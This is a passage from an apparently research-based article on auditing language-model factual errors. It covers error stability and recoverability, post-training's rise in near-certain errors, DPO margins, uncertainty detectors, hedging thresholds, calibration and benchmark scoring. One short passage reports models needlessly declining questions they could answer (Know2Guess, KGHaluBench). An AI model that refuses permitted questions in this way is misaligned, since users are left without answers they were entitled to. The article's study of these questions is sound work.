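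They then took 1,000 wrong answers that post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B had given with near certainty, and sampled ten new answers to each question at temperature 0.7. They report that 68.4% of Mistral's errors and 72.3% of Qwen's recurred. The right answer appeared at rates of only 7.1% for Mistral and 5.9% for Qwen. At temperature 1, recurrence fell to 44.1% for Mistral and 49.5% for Qwen.

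Huang and colleagues describe such figures in one place as a share of the errors and elsewhere as a share of the repeated answers. The first reading seems more likely. A three-token answer with a length-adjusted probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.95³, or 0.86, so about six in seven samples should return it even at temperature 1. A recurrence of 68.4% makes sense if an error counts only when all ten samples repeat it.

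That reading also makes the result less surprising, because the researchers selected these errors for their high probability, and probable answers recur. Under that reading, nearly a third of the wrong answers Mistral gave with near certainty would have changed at least once in ten samples. But a single conflicting answer in ten still leaves an agreement of 0.9, too high to raise much suspicion.

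### What post-training does to the signals

Near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. The table gives the main counts and the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, calculated from those counts.

| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Share of near-certain answers wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
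| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The tenfold to 35-fold increase somewhat exaggerates the harm, because near-certain correct answers also became more common, rising from 1,406 to 4,996 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The last two columns account for this and still show a three- to tenfold increase. A reader who can see the probabilities could nearly always trust a near-certain answer from a base model, but for three of the post-trained models, about one in four such answers was wrong.

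The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the published tables are inconsistent. Qwen3-8B's near-certain errors rise from 50 to 1,768 (35-fold) in the main comparison, but from 92 to 924 (tenfold) in a breakdown by question set. Post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6% in the main comparison, but raises it on both question sets in the breakdown. Near-certain errors increase sharply in both versions, so the evidence that they increase is much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple.

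Models with published intermediate versions show when the change happens. Tülu 3 starts from LLaMA-3.1-8B, which made 63 near-certain errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after preference optimization and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Correct answers also became more certain at each stage.

#### The effect of the chat format

Post-trained models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. Huang and colleagues removed this template to see how much of the increase came from the changed weights. In their introduction, they report the remaining increase as 4.1 to 6.0 times the base model's count, but their table includes a higher figure of 13.7 times, for Mistral-7B.

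They conclude that the weights account for most of the effect, but their counts don't support this. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 near-certain errors as a base model, 637 after post-training with the template, and 108 without it. Removing the template therefore eliminated 85% of the increase, compared with 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. The base models' prompts also included an instruction and two solved examples, while the post-trained models without a template received only the question.

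Both the weights and the format seem to matter, so an auditor should test a model in the chat format the user had. A bare prompt may bring back uncertainty that was absent from the original conversation.

#### The fall in semantic entropy's AUROC

In the paper, semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51, close to chance, for post-trained ones. If this result covered all answers, sampling would be useless on chat models of this kind.

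It probably doesn't. Huang and colleagues don't say which answers the two figures cover, and the 0.78 appears in none of their tables. The tables list AUROCs for sampling agreement of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, but only for near-certain answers. Such answers are likely to recur whether they are right or wrong, so s and r in the formula above are both high and the ceiling is low for any sampling method. If the 0.51 describes near-certain answers and the 0.78 describes all answers, the comparison is weak evidence about post-training.

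Earlier results are also evidence against a general collapse. In Farquhar and colleagues' test of six post-trained models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average.

Those models are now old, and Huang and colleagues tested nothing above 14 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models did not clearly avoid the problem, as Qwen3-14B made more near-certain errors than Qwen3-8B. Reasoning models may have the problem too, since Del and colleagues found that agreement became less informative after long reasoning. The share of errors that are stable in the largest commercial systems is unknown, so an auditor has to measure it.

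### Errors despite knowledge

A model may repeat a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Adi Simhi and colleagues, 2024) separates these errors from those caused by a lack of knowledge. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) adds certainty as a second dimension, because a model can be sure or unsure of its answer both when it knows the fact and when it doesn't.

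To find out what a model knows, researchers showed it three solved examples and then asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted six right answers as knowledge and six wrong ones as a lack of it. With these settings, three open models with seven to nine billion parameters each gave both right and wrong answers to only 3% to 5% of questions.

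The researchers next took the questions that a model had always answered correctly and changed the prompt. In one version, they asked for responses that were "truthful and meticulously accurate". Llama-3.1-8B, which had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, now answered "Arctic fox". Across the models and prompts, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Realistic prompts caused nearly as many errors as prompts with typos and an invitation to do badly.

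They tested their sorting of questions into known and unknown by steering the model, which means adding a fixed direction to its internal states to push it towards truthful answers. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help only when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. This difference supports the sorting, although steering left most errors on known questions uncorrected. The few corrections on unknown questions suggest that a model can answer wrongly six times and still know the answer.

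Simhi and colleagues focus mainly on errors that a model makes with high certainty although it has learned the right answer. They report that these errors occur in 9% to 43% of cases and are more consistent across prompts than other errors. They don't define in their introduction what these are percentages of, so the figures can't be compared with the 12% from SQuAD. They do show that high certainty in a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model never learned the right one.

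A July 2026 study found that a model can also have every fact it needs and fail to combine them. For example, it may answer correctly when asked separately who designed a bridge and where that engineer was born, but give the wrong birthplace when asked where the bridge's designer was born. The separate answers show that the model has both facts, but they don't make the error recoverable in the sense used here, because neither question is a rewording of the original. The error would be recoverable if an instruction to reason step by step led to the right answer, since that instruction adds no information.

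### Testing whether rewording helps

Kim and colleagues tested recoverability on a larger scale, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and studied the ones a model first got wrong. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question, combined them with three instructions to give only the answer, and ran each combination under five decoding settings. They counted an error as recoverable if any of these runs produced the right answer.

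The paraphrases didn't seem to give the answer away, since on average they left the probability of the right answer about the same for both recoverable and never-corrected errors. About ten paraphrases produced nearly the same labels as all 30.

With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were recoverable. This count is generous because combining ten paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings gives each question 150 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of being right by luck, 78% of questions would count as recoverable. Real attempts are far from independent, but the label still doesn't mean that the model reliably knew the answer. For the median recoverable question, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%.

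The researchers repeated the labelling after adding the instruction that allows "I don't know". Questions on which the model expressed some doubt but never gave a right answer form a separate group. The table shows the size of each group and the average share of its wrong answers that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed.

| | Never corrected, never in doubt | Recoverable | Never corrected, some doubt |
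|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" also allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" also allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors received only the original question, so the extra instruction changed how the questions were grouped but not the detectors' task. They were best at flagging questions on which the model expressed doubt somewhere, and they missed half of the small group in which it never did. Detectors varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points, so the gap between 50% and 36% is only suggestive.

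When the uncertainty-based methods flagged a wrong answer, they corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors but only 2% to 4% of those where the model had never given the right answer and never shown doubt. Some of this gap is expected because questions that a model gets wrong 150 times are likely to be hard for any method. Kim and colleagues argue that the gap is not just a result of how they defined the two groups, since it also appears for methods that involve no rewording.

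### Does "I don't know" show that a hedge was available?

Allowing "I don't know" as an answer cut the errors that were never corrected and never in doubt from 36% of cases to 4%. The model may have been able to hedge nearly all of them, since it expressed doubt once it was allowed to.

The result is weaker than that because a single expression of doubt decides the label. With the extra instruction, ten paraphrases and five decoding settings give a model about 50 new chances to say "I don't know". If it did so in a random 2% of them, 64% of questions would have at least one expression of doubt. A model that declines once in 50 attempts gets the same label as one that declines every time, but only declining every time would be good evidence about the answer the user saw.

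Kim and colleagues sort a question further only if the model's first answer is wrong, so their labels also don't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same instruction makes a model reject its own correct answer.

Huang and colleagues ran a test that helps with both problems. They took near-certain answers, half of them right and half wrong, and asked each question again with an instruction to reply "I do not know" unless completely confident. Each model got one attempt per question.

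| Model | Near-certain errors withdrawn or corrected | Near-certain correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.8% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference optimization | 18.3% | 8.0% |

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. When given one chance to express doubt, it abstained or hedged on 1.2% of its near-certain errors, and most of the 5% in the table came from other changes in its answers. The two studies used different instructions and selected different errors, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that much of the fall from 36% to 4% may come from giving the models so many chances.

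Qwen3-8B reacted far more strongly, but it also gave up a third of its correct answers. It responded "I don't know" about twice as often on errors as on correct answers. This is some evidence of doubt about the particular answer, but not enough on its own to conclude that the model should have hedged.

So the fall to 4% shows that these models can express doubt, under some prompt, about most of the errors they never correct. To show that a model could have hedged on a particular answer, an auditor should keep the user's wording and repeat the invitation about ten times. If the model says "I don't know" eight times out of ten, but only one time in ten on similar questions that it answers correctly, it had a usable sign of doubt.

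### Signs of doubt that sampling misses

A model's output probabilities can help detect a wrong answer that stays the same across samples. Huang and colleagues compared 500 right and 500 wrong near-certain answers from each of two post-trained models. As described above, sampling agreement had an AUROC close to 0.5. Token probability did better even in this narrow range, with 0.661 for Mistral-7B and 0.723 for Qwen3-8B, so an answer with a probability of 0.96 was more likely to be wrong than one at 0.99. The entropy of the output probabilities reached 0.686 and 0.732.

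About a quarter of the near-certain answers were wrong. Discarding the fifth with the highest output entropy raised accuracy only slightly, from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. Linear probes were somewhat better at separating right from wrong near-certain answers, with AUROCs of about 0.8 in the later layers of three Mistral-7B versions. However, the researchers trained and tested the probes on the same kinds of question, and such probes often fail on new kinds.

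Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped detectors by type of signal. Methods that read internal states were the best of the uncertainty-based methods at catching errors that no rewording corrected. Methods that rely on the model's wording were the worst at this but the best at catching questions where the model expressed doubt. Each group contained only two to four methods, so the ranking may change as researchers test more methods.

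Rewording the question is another way to look for doubt, and it works on closed models. For the median recoverable error, the right answer appeared in 13% to 17% of paraphrases. At that rate, ten independent rewordings would include it at least once about 75% to 84% of the time, and the auditor would see a conflict without needing to know which answer was right. But if the other rewordings all repeated the wrong answer, agreement on that answer would still be well above 0.8. Correct answers can also change under new prompts, as the polar bear did, so an auditor also needs to know how often that happens in the model being audited.

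### The proper charge for each kind of error

Stability and recoverability together determine what we can fairly blame the model or its developer for. The table covers only cases where the model didn't hedge and the task allowed it to.

| | Some rewording brings out the right answer | No tested rewording does |
|---|---|---|
| **Unstable** | "KRAS G12D" as the target of sotorasib. **Avoidable failure:** the model should have hedged, and comparing several answers might also have corrected it. | A new function for the protein stard10 in each sample. **Avoidable failure:** the model should have hedged or declined, although only new information would have given it the answer. |
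| **Stable** | "Arctic fox" for Greenland's national animal, if the model repeats it under that prompt. **Unreliable recall:** also an avoidable failure if rewording or an internal signal would have exposed the doubt. | "1851" as the year the University of San Diego was founded (it was 1949), if no rewording corrects it. **Missing or faulty knowledge:** an honest mistake unless an internal signal gave it away. |

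The San Diego answer comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that Mistral-7B gave it a probability of 0.976 and did not rank the right answer near the top in any layer they examined. They didn't try rewording the question, so the San Diego answer's place in the table is provisional.

Whether an unstable error is recoverable doesn't affect whether the model should have hedged. It should have hedged its answers about stard10 and sotorasib equally, because conflicting samples were available for both. Recoverability does affect the remedy, since a developer can improve the sotorasib answer by changing how the system generates answers, while the stard10 answer needs a source of facts.

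When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, checking whether another prompt produces the right one can change our judgment of whether it should have hedged. In the polar bear example, the model had the right answer, and a different prompt would have produced it. Whether it should have hedged still depends on how much doubt rewording the question would have revealed at the time. Learning afterwards that one paraphrase in 30 works is a reason to improve the model's recall, but it is only weak evidence that the model should have hedged.

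### Errors that only training could have prevented

Some stable wrong answers show no usable sign of doubt under any test. Nobody can fault such an answer for lacking a hedge, but the developer may still have been able to prevent the error. The model may have learned a falsehood from its training data, or post-training may have removed uncertainty that the base model had.

Where the developer has published the base model, an auditor can try to tell these causes apart. If the base model's answers vary and the post-trained model repeats one wrong answer every time, post-training probably removed the variation that would have signalled the error. If both models repeat the same error, the cause more likely lies in the pretraining data. The auditor should ask both models the same question at the same temperature, and test the post-trained model with and without its chat template, since the template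 alone can raise certainty substantially.

Huang and colleagues trace part of the lost uncertainty to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, the model minimizes

loss = −log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Δ measures how far training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β is a constant. The slope of this loss is −β σ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ, so increasing Δ always lowers the loss, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify preferring one answer. The slope flattens as Δ grows, and by the time βΔ reaches 3.8 its magnitude is less than a twentieth of its initial value.

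Their remedy is to stop rewarding the gap beyond a limit. They replace βΔ with the smaller of βΔ and

M = 3.8 × exp(−H / log V)

where H is the starting model's token entropy at the beginning of the answer and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The limit is lower when the starting model was less certain.

After eight passes over the same preference data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 near-certain errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the limited version. Accuracy was also higher with the limit, at 47.6% instead of 43.8%. After a single pass, however, the error counts differed by only 2.4% (1,630 and 1,591). The model had already made 1,615 near-certain errors before this training, so the limit mostly prevented new damage from overtraining and did little to undo the effects of earlier post-training.

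The limited version also made sampling somewhat more useful. Among near-certain answers, the AUROC of sampling agreement was 0.658, compared with 0.508 after ordinary DPO. The set of near-certain answers differed between the two models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that some stable errors come from training choices.

When a model lacks a fact or has it wrong, letting the model look it up doesn't always work. Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the correct information alongside questions it had answered wrongly with near certainty, and about a third of its new answers were still wrong.

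## Setting the threshold and reaching a verdict

Almost every answer is somewhat uncertain, so an auditor has to decide how much uncertainty calls for a hedge. This threshold depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that builds in this comparison. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

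expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t leaves p − t, so answering beats "I don't know" only when p is greater than t.

Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, so the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and the model should answer. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and the model should say that it doesn't know. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

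Outside a test, the auditor can calculate the threshold t from the consequences of right and wrong answers. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, then t = L/(1 + L). For a chemist who would save a week with the right answer and lose nine weeks with the wrong one, L is 9 and t is 0.9.

Users rarely say how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes, from a correct answer to no answer to a wrong one. The auditor therefore has to choose a value for L, and should report whether other plausible values would change the verdict.

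### Where a hedged answer fits

The rule has no score for a hedged answer such as "I think it was 1912". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every kind of answer, and their 2026 paper leaves hedged wording to future evaluations.

One option is to reduce both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one when the answer is hedged. Suppose t is 0.5, and a hedge lowers the reward to 0.8 and the penalty to 0.4 (invented numbers).

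| Reply | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| Hedged answer | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.32 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flat answer beats the hedged one when 0.2p > 0.6(1 − p), or when p is above 0.75. The hedged answer beats "I don't know" when p is above one third. If hedging weren't an option, the model should answer flatly whenever p is above 0.5. Hedging loses less than silence when the answer is right, so it is the best choice even between 0.5 and 0.75, where silence would be worse than a flat answer. The rest of this section uses 0.75 as the threshold for hedging.

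A finer score could use decisiveness, d, the probability that a reader would give to the answer being correct, judging from its wording. In the 2026 version of the rule, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and declining to answer earns t, which leads to the same decisions as before. If readers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each reader acts on an answer only when d is above their threshold, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − d)²/2 on average and a wrong one scores (1 − d²)/2.

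When p is 0.6, the expected score is 0.62 for a flat answer with a decisiveness of 0.95, 0.68 for a hedge that conveys 60%, and 0.50 for no answer. The best wording always conveys exactly p, because this score is a rescaled Brier score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes the general result behind this, that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores.

Both scoring methods assume that readers pay attention to hedges, but Kalai and colleagues warn that some users disregard low-confidence warnings. For those users, a hedged error does as much damage as an unhedged one, so the choice is again between answering and not answering.

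### Turning a score into a chance of being right

The threshold applies to the probability that an answer is correct, which is not the same as sampling agreement. Among answers with an agreement of 0.6, 40% or 80% may be correct, depending on the model and the questions.

To convert agreement into a chance of being right, the auditor needs a separate set of questions with known answers. These should resemble the questions under judgment, and the model should answer them with the same prompt and settings. The auditor computes the agreement for each answer, groups answers with similar scores, and records the share of right answers in each group. Suppose 200 answers have an agreement between 0.5 and 0.7, and 84 of them are right. An agreement of 0.6 then corresponds to a 42% chance of being right, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 49%, which is well below the hedging threshold of 75%.

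Isotonic regression also estimates accuracy from the score, but without fixed groups. It fits a curve on which estimated accuracy never falls as the score rises. Moon used it to convert P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, for 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. A program then gave the model's answer only if the converted probability was above t.

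| Threshold t | Share of questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

Without the conversion, the program did worse than if it had never answered. It scored 0.65 when it compared the raw P(True) with a threshold of 0.75, while never answering scores 0.75. For one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, Moon also varied the number of labelled questions used for the conversion. The result was slightly worse than never answering with 100 labels and slightly better with 200. Using all 2,540 improved it only a little more.

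The labelled questions also have to resemble the questions being audited. Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the program answered 29% of the PopQA questions and again did worse than if it had never answered. Fitting the conversion on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA made the program too cautious. An auditor who calibrates on easy questions will therefore excuse too many unhedged answers to hard ones.

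### Telling the model the threshold

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to it. If models did this reliably, an auditor could reach a verdict from their behaviour, because a model that answered at a threshold of t = 0.75 would have estimated its chance of being right at above 75%.

Models don't yet do this well. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

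Moon's smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. An added line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, their choices barely followed the threshold. A model that abstains often may therefore be reacting to the wording of the instruction.

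Training may help a model follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training a single model to behave differently at different stated thresholds, with results on competition mathematics. Moon also tried this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 on two thresholds, but the model answered 17% of questions at an unfamiliar threshold of 0.3 and 31% at the stricter 0.5, when it should have answered more at the lower one. For now, the auditor should apply the threshold to measured signals rather than rely on the model to apply it.

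### Why hindsight misleads

The same sign of doubt appears on wrong answers and on right ones, such as "1915" for the bridge, but it looks like a missed warning once we know the answer is wrong.

To judge a sign fairly, we have to count the right answers it flags as well as the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 unhedged answers, of which 250 are wrong, and a flag based on low agreement among samples marks 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones (invented rates).

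| | Wrong | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 100 | 600 | 86% |
| All answers | 250 | 750 | 75% |

A flagged answer has a 50% chance of being right, which is below the 75% threshold, so the model should hedge it. The 150 flagged errors were avoidable failures if the task allowed a hedge. The 150 flagged right answers needed a hedge just as much, because they were equally uncertain when the model gave them. The other 100 errors were unflagged, as were the remaining 600 right answers, so this flag is no reason to blame the model for stating those errors without a hedge.

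With the scores from the earlier table, stating all 1,000 answers flatly earns 750 − 250 = 500 points. Hedging the 300 flagged answers raises the total to 560. Hedging all 1,000 also earns 500, because the points lost on right answers equal the points saved on wrong ones.

The verdict also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the same flag would mark 30 of them along with 190 right answers. About 86% of flagged answers would then be right, and an unhedged answer would be reasonable despite the flag. The same agreement score may therefore justify a hedge on questions about obscure films but not on questions about capital cities.

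Hindsight can also affect the choice of threshold. An auditor who sees that a well-known error had an agreement of 0.7 can condemn it by setting the cut-off at 0.75 or excuse it by choosing 0.65. Trying many signals creates a similar problem. If five independent signals each flag 20% of right answers, 67% of right answers will have at least one flag. Real signals overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an auditor who keeps looking will usually find a signal that flags the answer. Auditors can avoid both problems by choosing the signals, the way of combining them and the threshold before looking at the answers under judgment.

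### What silence would cost

A model could withhold its flagged answers instead of hedging them. In the count above, this would cut wrong answers from 250 to 100 and right ones from 750 to 600. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining would prevent the flagged errors, but to prevent the other 100, the model would have to withhold answers that show no sign of uncertainty.

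The simulation by Yona and colleagues shows how quickly the loss grows. They generated 25,000 artificial confidence scores, which tended to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones, with a large overlap. They then used isotonic regression to calibrate the scores almost perfectly, so that any remaining loss came from weak discrimination.

To cut errors from 250 to 50 in 1,000 questions at an AUROC of 0.71, the model would have to withhold 200 wrong answers and 390 right ones, which is the 52% loss mentioned earlier. It would then answer only 410 questions, and about one in eight of those answers would still be wrong.

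The flag in the invented count has an AUROC of 0.70, almost the same as the simulation's, but it catches 60% of the errors while marking 20% of the right answers. Under the simulation's distributions, catching 60% of the errors would mean marking about 29% of the right answers.

Real models can do better than the simulation. Kalai and colleagues (2026) also tried a simple agreement check. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The paper reports accuracy and accuracy minus errors, so subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers.

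| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the errors and one seventh of the right answers. In the simulation, removing that share of errors would also remove about 38% of the right answers. Removing more errors would need a stricter check, which would probably remove more right answers for each error removed. The models date from 2025, but the result suggests that many errors by large commercial systems were detectable. However, a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong, and the check missed these errors because the two answers it compared matched.

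### How benchmarks count errors and abstentions

Developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, so a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for that answer and one, WildBench, gave partial credit.

The scores in use set very different thresholds for guessing.

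| Score | Effect of a wrong answer | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Same as "I don't know" | 0 |
| F1, used with SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | Lowers the accuracy of attempted answers | Half the model's current F1 |
| Omniscience Index | Loses as much as a right answer earns | 50% |
| Net score in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card | Loses as much as a right answer earns | 50% |
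| Kalai and colleagues' rule at t = 0.75 | Loses three times as much as a right answer earns | 75% |

SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, scores models by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. F1 equals twice the number of right answers divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. If a model attempts one more question and has probability p of being right, the numerator grows by 2p on average and the denominator by 1, so the attempt raises the score on average whenever p is above half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.5 therefore gains on average from any guess that has more than a 25% chance of being right.

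The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. That gives o4-mini the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher on F1 (0.23 to 0.21) and much higher when the percentage of wrong answers is subtracted from the percentage of right ones (−5 to −56). On SimpleQA Verified, Yona and colleagues found that most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while the models with fewer errors declined often.

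The Omniscience Index comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The index is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although its 36% accuracy was below the 39% of both Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

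The same paper also reports a "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, and it was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Because the rate excludes questions the model got right, it is higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. GPT-5 failed to get 61% of questions right and gave a wrong answer to 81% of those, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

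Abstaining more often can greatly lower a model's hallucination rate without changing what it gets right. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the tested subjects acceptably, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30% and Gemma's was 59%, because Llama declined far more often. A test should also count needless abstention. *Know2Guess* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B declined 36% of the questions it was expected to answer, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B declined about 6%.

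These scores don't show which wrong answers were avoidable. A model loses as many points for a falsehood it repeats in every sample as for a wrong date it picks at random from two. Hedging can also go unrewarded, because Jackson and colleagues reserve the "not attempted" grade for replies that give no answer. "I think it's 28.0, but I'm not sure" would apparently count as incorrect if the figure was wrong.

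### A procedure for judging a wrong answer

The auditor should complete the first three steps before looking at the answers under judgment.

1. Estimate the costs of a flat error, a hedged error and a needless hedge, and derive the thresholds for hedging and for abstaining.
2. Choose the signals, the number of samples, the temperature and a way of combining the signals. A plain average of agreement and stated confidence is a reasonable start, since Del and colleagues found that it beat either signal alone.
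3. Convert the combined score into a chance of being right, using separate questions with known answers.
4. Confirm that the answer is wrong on the reading the user most likely meant, and that the wording leaves the wrong claim unhedged.
5. Check whether the task left room for a hedge, or at least for "I don't know".
6. Repeat the question with the user's wording and the product's settings, and compare the samples with the answer the user received. Read the conflicting samples to see whether they answer the same question.
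7. Collect the other chosen signals, convert the combined score and compare the result with the threshold. Also compare it with the model's usual accuracy on such questions.

The final comparison in step 7 matters when a model is weak on a whole subject. If it gets only 40% of questions about minor films right, every answer falls below 0.75, including those with the strongest signals. The developer then has good reason to add a general warning about that subject, but the model's signals did not mark the answer being judged as more doubtful than its others. A verdict of avoidable failure should require an estimate below both the threshold and the model's usual accuracy.

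### Five wrong answers

The table applies the procedure with a hedging threshold of 0.75. Its signals are invented, except for the bridge samples and the probability for Saskatoon.

| Wrong answer | Signals | Verdict | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" for the bridge | Agreement 0.4 | Avoidable failure | Firm |
| "Saskatoon" as the capital of Saskatchewan | Agreement 1, token probability 0.987, stated confidence 95% | Honest mistake | Firm only for the signals tested |
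| A wrong treaty date | Agreement 1, stated confidence 40% | Probably an avoidable failure | The signals conflict |
| A book's release date, when the user meant the film | Agreement 0.5, with the other samples dating the film | Failure to clarify | Depends on how the user would read the question |
| "B" on a form that accepts one letter | Agreement 0.4 | Not an avoidable failure | Firm |

#### Low agreement

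Suppose the separate questions show that answers with an agreement of 0.4 are right 35% of the time. With only ten samples, the true agreement for "1912" could be as high as 0.69. If answers at that level are right 60% of the time, the estimate is still below the 0.75 threshold and the verdict doesn't change. An answer with an observed agreement of 0.8 would need many more samples, because its interval would probably span the threshold.

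The verdict shows only that a hedge was missing. To show that the model itself could have expressed uncertainty, the auditor still has to prompt it to do so, as described earlier.

#### Full agreement and confident signals

The verdict on Saskatoon could still change if a rewording or a hidden-state probe exposed doubt, so the auditor should list the signals tested.

This case also shows why the estimate needs to be compared with both the threshold and the reliability of the model's other answers. Qwen3-8B, the model that named Saskatoon, was right in about 74% of its near-certain answers, just below the threshold of 0.75. But those answers were still much more reliable than its others, so there was no particular reason to hedge on Saskatoon. The low accuracy is a reason to retrain the model or give users a general warning about it.

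#### Full agreement but low stated confidence

The two signals conflict, so the verdict depends on how well each predicts correctness on other answers. Suppose 90% of the model's answers with full agreement are right. Suppose also that the model states a confidence of 40% or less for 6% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example of 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Of 1,000 answers with full agreement, 54 right ones and 40 wrong ones would have a stated confidence that low. An answer with both signals would have about a 57% chance of being right, which is low enough to require a hedge.

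If the model instead stated low confidence in 36% of its right answers, the chance of being right would be 89%, and the unhedged wording would be defensible. The calculation also assumes that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well when the samples fully agree as when they don't. An auditor can check this by limiting the comparison to answers with full agreement. Without that check, the verdict should stay at "probably".

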